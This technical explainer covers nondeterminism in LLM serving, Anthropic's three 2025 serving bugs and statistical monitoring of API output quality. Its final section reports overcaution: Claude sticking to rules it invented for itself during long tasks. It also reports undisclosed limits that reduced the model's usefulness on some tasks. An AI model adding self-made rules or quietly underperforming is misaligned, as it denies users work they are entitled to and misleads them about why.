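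One likely reason is cost, which Gond and colleagues think may be why operators mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging and verification. LMSYS also recommends its own mode mainly for those purposes. A guarantee would also be hard to keep over time. Zhao and colleagues' method, for example, guarantees the same text only if the hardware, software version and number of GPUs stay the same, and a large host changes all of these regularly.

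A developer who needs exact repetition can run a downloadable model on SGLang or vLLM, turn on deterministic mode and keep the whole installation unchanged. If the same invoice arrives twice, reusing the saved result takes much less compute than running the model again.

### What determinism helps with

Debugging benefits most from reproducible output. If a customer reports that the software misread an invoice, the developer can resend the request and see the same error. With a hosted model, the second attempt may be correct, leaving the developer little to investigate.

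A deterministic server also makes exact regression tests possible. Mercer Dental's developer could compare the responses to the 50 checked invoices character by character, and any difference would mean that something in the installation had changed. The test would also flag a harmless kernel update, so the developer would still have to check whether the values were right.

A repeatable model also helps auditors, who can reproduce a response when a bank or hospital has to show how its software reached a decision. If the host's software is deterministic, an outsider with the same model and equipment can check that the host ran the model it advertised.

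Much of the research is motivated by training instead. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Serving software usually writes the answers, and separate training software recomputes their probabilities. If the two round differently, the adjustment uses slightly wrong probabilities. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the scores collapsed partway through training when the lab left this mismatch uncorrected. Training ran smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, but a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse, with less overhead. In a smaller test on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues' model reached 73% accuracy with exact matching and 60% with the usual software. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the training software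 for its V4 model.

### What it leaves unsolved

A deterministic server repeats wrong answers as consistently as right ones, and Qin and colleagues say that their definition of determinism doesn't require correct output. The server also repeats the effects of faulty code, such as the compiler bug that affected how Anthropic's servers picked tokens in August 2025. Because its responses can't vary, repeating a request at temperature zero no longer shows when an answer is uncertain.

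Determinism guarantees the same output only when the prompt's tokens are exactly the same. If the supplier forwards the invoice with an extra line in the email, the model receives a new prompt, and a near-tie between two possible next tokens may go the other way.

The prompt can change without the developer noticing. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so the same request contains different tokens after midnight. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, the date change alone made runs on different GPUs that spanned two days disagree on up to 37.6% of prompts. The disagreement looked just like a hardware effect, but it disappeared when they kept the date constant. Anyone investigating a changed response should first compare the full text that reached the model.

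### The case against determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that determinism is the wrong goal for language models. A model assigns a probability to every possible response, and a system that always returns the same one hides the rest. This can conceal that the model is unsure, knows several ways to solve a problem, or occasionally produces something dangerous.

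Their argument is strongest on safety testing. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of its sampled responses to a prompt. A single greedy run will probably produce a harmless response, and repeating it on a deterministic server will produce the same one. With 300 sampled responses, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once ($1-0.99^{300}$).

Their experiments support the broader claim less well. They tested 17 models on original and reworded questions from four language-understanding tasks, then divided the accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. Claude's ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with one greedy answer, and between 0.85 and 0.91 when the researchers took the most common of ten sampled answers. But the two methods differ in the number of answers as well as in sampling, and a vote among ten is usually more accurate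 than a single attempt, so the comparison shows the value of asking several times.

It also has little bearing on batch-invariant kernels, which do not force a model to use temperature zero. With SGLang's seeds, a developer can sample ten different answers and reproduce all ten later. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental variation, and accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training.

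Accidental variation is a poor substitute for sampling because rounding errors reflect the state of the server, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how sure the model was. If rounding could flip the choice between "Queens" and "New York City", the two must have been almost equally probable. Sampling would have produced each of them often, but the server produced "Queens" 992 times out of 1,000.

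Joshi and colleagues also distinguish identical text from stable meaning, which they consider enough for most applications. Mercer Dental's ledger, for example, needs only the same supplier, date and total each time. A schema, a supplier lookup and a check on the sums do more to ensure that than bit-identical output would.

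## Anthropic's three serving bugs of August 2025

A developer can pin the model version, specify the host and still get worse responses for a few weeks, as happened to users of Claude in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three bugs in the company's serving stack that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
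|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began to roll out |
| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 4 September |
| | Possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 26 August; until 12 September on Opus 3 |

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. It sells access directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The second and third faults affected only Anthropic's own service. The first also affected the cloud services, but on a much smaller scale. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

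### Requests on the wrong servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Responses from those servers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

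Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, follow-up requests usually went back to it. Some people therefore got repeated bad responses while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Although the fault affected few requests at most times, the share was large because people send a coding agent many messages. If 1% of messages were misrouted independently, someone who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

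### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

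Anthropic did not yet offer schema enforcement, so a stray token could have made a JSON record invalid. Enforcement would have prevented only part of the damage. A grammar can block a Thai character where a brace belongs, but it allows Thai characters inside strings, so a corrupted supplier name such as "Harlow สวัสดี Ltd" would still fit the schema.

### Top-k and top-p selection

The third bug was in the code that chooses the next token. Most services that sample draw from only part of the vocabulary. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed why in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Sampling from the whole vocabulary produced incoherent text, which they attributed to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are sampled too often.

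Top-k selection keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p selection, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases, the software then rescales the remaining probabilities, as it does when a grammar blocks tokens. Suppose the model has written `Harlow Paper` and the candidates for the next token are these:

| Next token | Probability | After top-k, $k=2$ | After top-p, $p=0.9$ |
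|---|---|---|---|
| ` Ltd` | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| closing quotation mark | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| ` Limited` | 10% | – | 11% |
| ` Co` | 5% | – | – |
| ` Inc` | 3% | – | – |
| ` PLC` | 2% | – | – |

Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated in a few of them. If ` Ltd` had a probability of 95%, top-p with a threshold of 0.95 or lower would keep only that token, while top-k with k = 2 would still allow a second. Anthropic typically uses a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which removes only the least likely tokens.

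Neither method should ever remove the most probable token. If a bug removes it, the effect depends on the alternatives. Without ` Ltd`, the record would probably say "Harlow Paper" or "Harlow Paper Limited", and a bookkeeper would accept either. But suppose the model is about to write the total, and the digit `1` has a probability of 99.2%, `2` has 0.5% and the other digits share the remaining 0.3%. If the software drops the `1` and rescales the rest, it writes `2` five times in eight, and the record still fits the schema but has the wrong total.

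### How the most probable token disappeared

To apply top-p, the software has to sort the tokens by probability. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over tens of chips, and the sort has to be coordinated across them. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and engineers added a workaround.

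The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. The model computed probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, could keep some steps in 32 bits because that runs faster. Two steps that should have used the same value for the highest probability could therefore use different ones.

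A simplified example shows how that can lose a token. The top token's probability is 0.4730 in 32 bits, which rounds to about 0.4727 in BF16. If one step finds the maximum in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, the second step removes the top token because 0.4727 is less than 0.4730.

By August 2025, the engineers had tracked down the mismatch. On 26 August, they deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed it, and they removed the December workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in an operation called approximate top-k.

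Sorting a whole vocabulary exactly is slow on these chips. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster method, which Google's numerical library JAX offers as a built-in function. It divides the values into bins and keeps only the largest in each. With the six tokens above in three bins, (60, 3), (20, 10) and (5, 2), it keeps 60, 20 and 5. The true top three are 60, 20 and 10, but the method misses the 10 because it shares a bin with the 20.

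With $L$ bins, Chern and colleagues estimate the expected share of the true top $K$ that survives as

$$\left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{K-1}$$

JAX's documentation gives a default target of 95%, which takes about 760 bins for the top 40 tokens. The 40th most probable token then has about a 5% chance of being lost because it shares a bin with a more probable one. The chance is one in 760 for the second most probable token and zero for the most probable. A correct version of the method therefore loses mostly improbable tokens, which does little harm.

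The version that XLA compiled for Anthropic sometimes returned completely wrong results, including lists without the top token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. XLA compiles code for arrays of a fixed size, so changing the batch size can change the machine instructions and whether they are faulty. The rounding differences in the Thinking Machines experiment also depend on batch size, but they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, whereas this bug could remove a token that was far ahead.

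The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and saw complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

Anthropic's lasting fix was to use exact top-k, whose speed penalty turned out to be much smaller than before, and to do more of the arithmetic in 32 bits. It warned that this could slightly change which tokens fall inside the top-p threshold, so a few developers might want to adjust their top-p setting. They can't do so on Claude Sonnet 5, which, as Willison noted at its release, no longer supports top-p, top-k or temperature.

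### Why detection took weeks

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 9 September, in the status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025), it told Sonnet 4 users that a bug had affected them since 5 August. Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025) notes that the company had already reported a separate 56.5 hours of trouble on Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's notice listed the Haiku bug as resolved, but on 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the affected models.

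Before release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials on a small group of users. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer may not detect it. The tests were also noisy. For example, if a model normally scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and all failed, the score would drop by about 0.6 points, which is half the standard error of a single run.

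Privacy rules also slowed the search because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad responses. The three bugs were also hard to trace because they produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

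InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) collected reactions from outside engineers, who were sympathetic but had criticisms. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running on three kinds of chip was worth the effect on development speed and customer experience. The programmer Mike Hearn pointed to an apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results for someone to read. A check that the approximate method always returns the true top token, run at many batch sizes, would not have found the routing error but might well have found the third bug. However, a bug that vanishes when neighbouring operations change can also pass a test in isolation.

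Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish working code from broken code more reliably, and tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems, which is the measure most likely to reveal misrouting. It had already added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### How many calls it takes to see a change

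A developer who calls the API can look for such faults too, but rare ones need a lot of traffic. Suppose 1% of responses normally fail the format check, and the developer wants to know whether the rate has risen to 2%. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed (5% significance) and detects a real change 80% of the time (80% power). If the two rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of calls needed in each period is roughly

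$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The two constants come from the normal distribution, for 5% significance and 80% power. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.0295 / 0.0001$, or about 2,300 calls before the change and 2,300 after it.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Calls needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08% | 250,000 |
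| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |

The first row resembles the routing error in its early weeks, if one misrouted request in ten had failed the format check. Few customers send half a million requests in a month. Mercer Dental, with perhaps 50 invoices a day, would need data from 46 days before the error began and 46 days after to notice even a doubling of its failure rate. The routing error was largely over in 30 days.

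If months of logs have already established a normal failure rate of 1%, a developer needs only about 1,000 new calls to detect a rise to 2%. A fault is much easier to detect if it causes a symptom that normally never occurs. If a fault puts Thai characters into one response in 1,000, a developer who searches for them has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 calls. If the same fault were counted only as a rise in format failures from 1% to 1.1%, detecting it would take about 160,000 calls in each of the two periods being compared.

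### A monitor for production calls

A practical monitor therefore keeps several separate counts for every call.

| What to record | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|
| Parse failures | New fences or commentary; corrupted tokens |
| Schema violations | A new model version; enforcement silently switched off |
| Characters from unexpected scripts | Faulty token selection |
| Output length in tokens | Truncation; a changed prompt or reasoning setting |
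| Finish reasons | More refusals or cut-offs; missing tool calls |
| Failed value checks, such as `adds_up` | Wrong values in valid records |

The last row matters most for a fault like the missing top token, which can change a digit without breaking the format.

The program should count format failures on the first attempt, before it strips code fences or retries. If the failure rate doubles to 2%, three independent attempts still leave only 0.0008% of requests unanswered, so a developer who tracks only unanswered requests would not notice the increase.

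To find unexpected characters, the program can compare the alphabets in the response with those in the prompt:

```python
import unicodedata

def scripts(text):
    return {unicodedata.name(c, "?").split()[0]
            for c in text if c.isalpha()}

unexpected = scripts(response_text) - scripts(prompt_text)
```

If the prompt contains an English invoice and the response includes a Thai greeting, `unexpected` contains `THAI`. If the response repeats a supplier's Chinese name from the invoice, the check does not trigger, because those characters are also in the prompt.

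*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of failures that ordinary monitoring misses, also recommends tracking the distribution of output lengths, because a model can change without raising errors. Detecting a change in an average takes fewer calls than detecting a change in how often a rare event occurs. Detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation in average length takes about 390 calls in each period.

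A monitor that tests every day at 5% significance would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of months ($1-0.95^{30}$), and the developer would soon ignore it. A stricter limit works better. With 500 calls a day and a normal failure rate of 1%, a typical day has five failures, and an alarm set at 12 or more failures would go off by chance about twice a year. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would go off on about 30% of days, so the developer would usually know within three or four days.

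The logs should record the model and platform for each call as well as the host, because Anthropic's faults affected some models and platforms much more than others. Splitting the counts into many groups leaves fewer calls in each, so small customers may do better with one overall count that they break down only after an alarm. The developer should then rerun the 50 checked invoices. If the results are as good as before, the cause may be the incoming documents, such as poor scans from a new supplier. If the results are worse, the developer can send the invoices to the same model on another platform and switch if the results there are good.

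Automatic tests can also detect model changes cheaply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for very short prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, repeated requests return both tokens, but a tiny change to the model breaks the tie and one of them stops appearing. The team sent five such prompts three times a day to each of 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year for each service.

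This method would probably have missed the routing error in its early weeks. At 15 requests a day, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would appear about once every eight days, and Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days. The method also works best at temperature zero, which the newest Claude models no longer accept. The hourly probability checks in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* require token probabilities, which only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter returned.

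### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In the spring of 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, found three causes, all in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. It went back on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
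- On 26 March, it deployed a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls until the fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

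The changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents, but not the API. Mercer Dental's extraction program would not have been affected if it called the API directly, but an agent built on the SDK could have become worse even with the same pinned model.

The engineers investigating the problems faced some of the same obstacles as in 2025. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither the company's tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug had also passed human and automated code review. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find, and one of them suppressed the bug in most of the sessions the engineers tried.

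Anthropic wrote in April that it never intentionally degrades its models. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in June the company released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that deliberately made it less effective on some tasks without telling users. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". When similar complaints returned in November, a spokesman said that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2, but did not degrade answers about AI research while serving them. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. A deliberate limit and a bug can look the same from outside, so a developer can tell from counts that responses have changed, but not why.

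After the April incident, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code and that it would improve its automated code review. It would run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt, and engineers would continue to remove lines one at a time to see what each does. It promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make responses worse. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.
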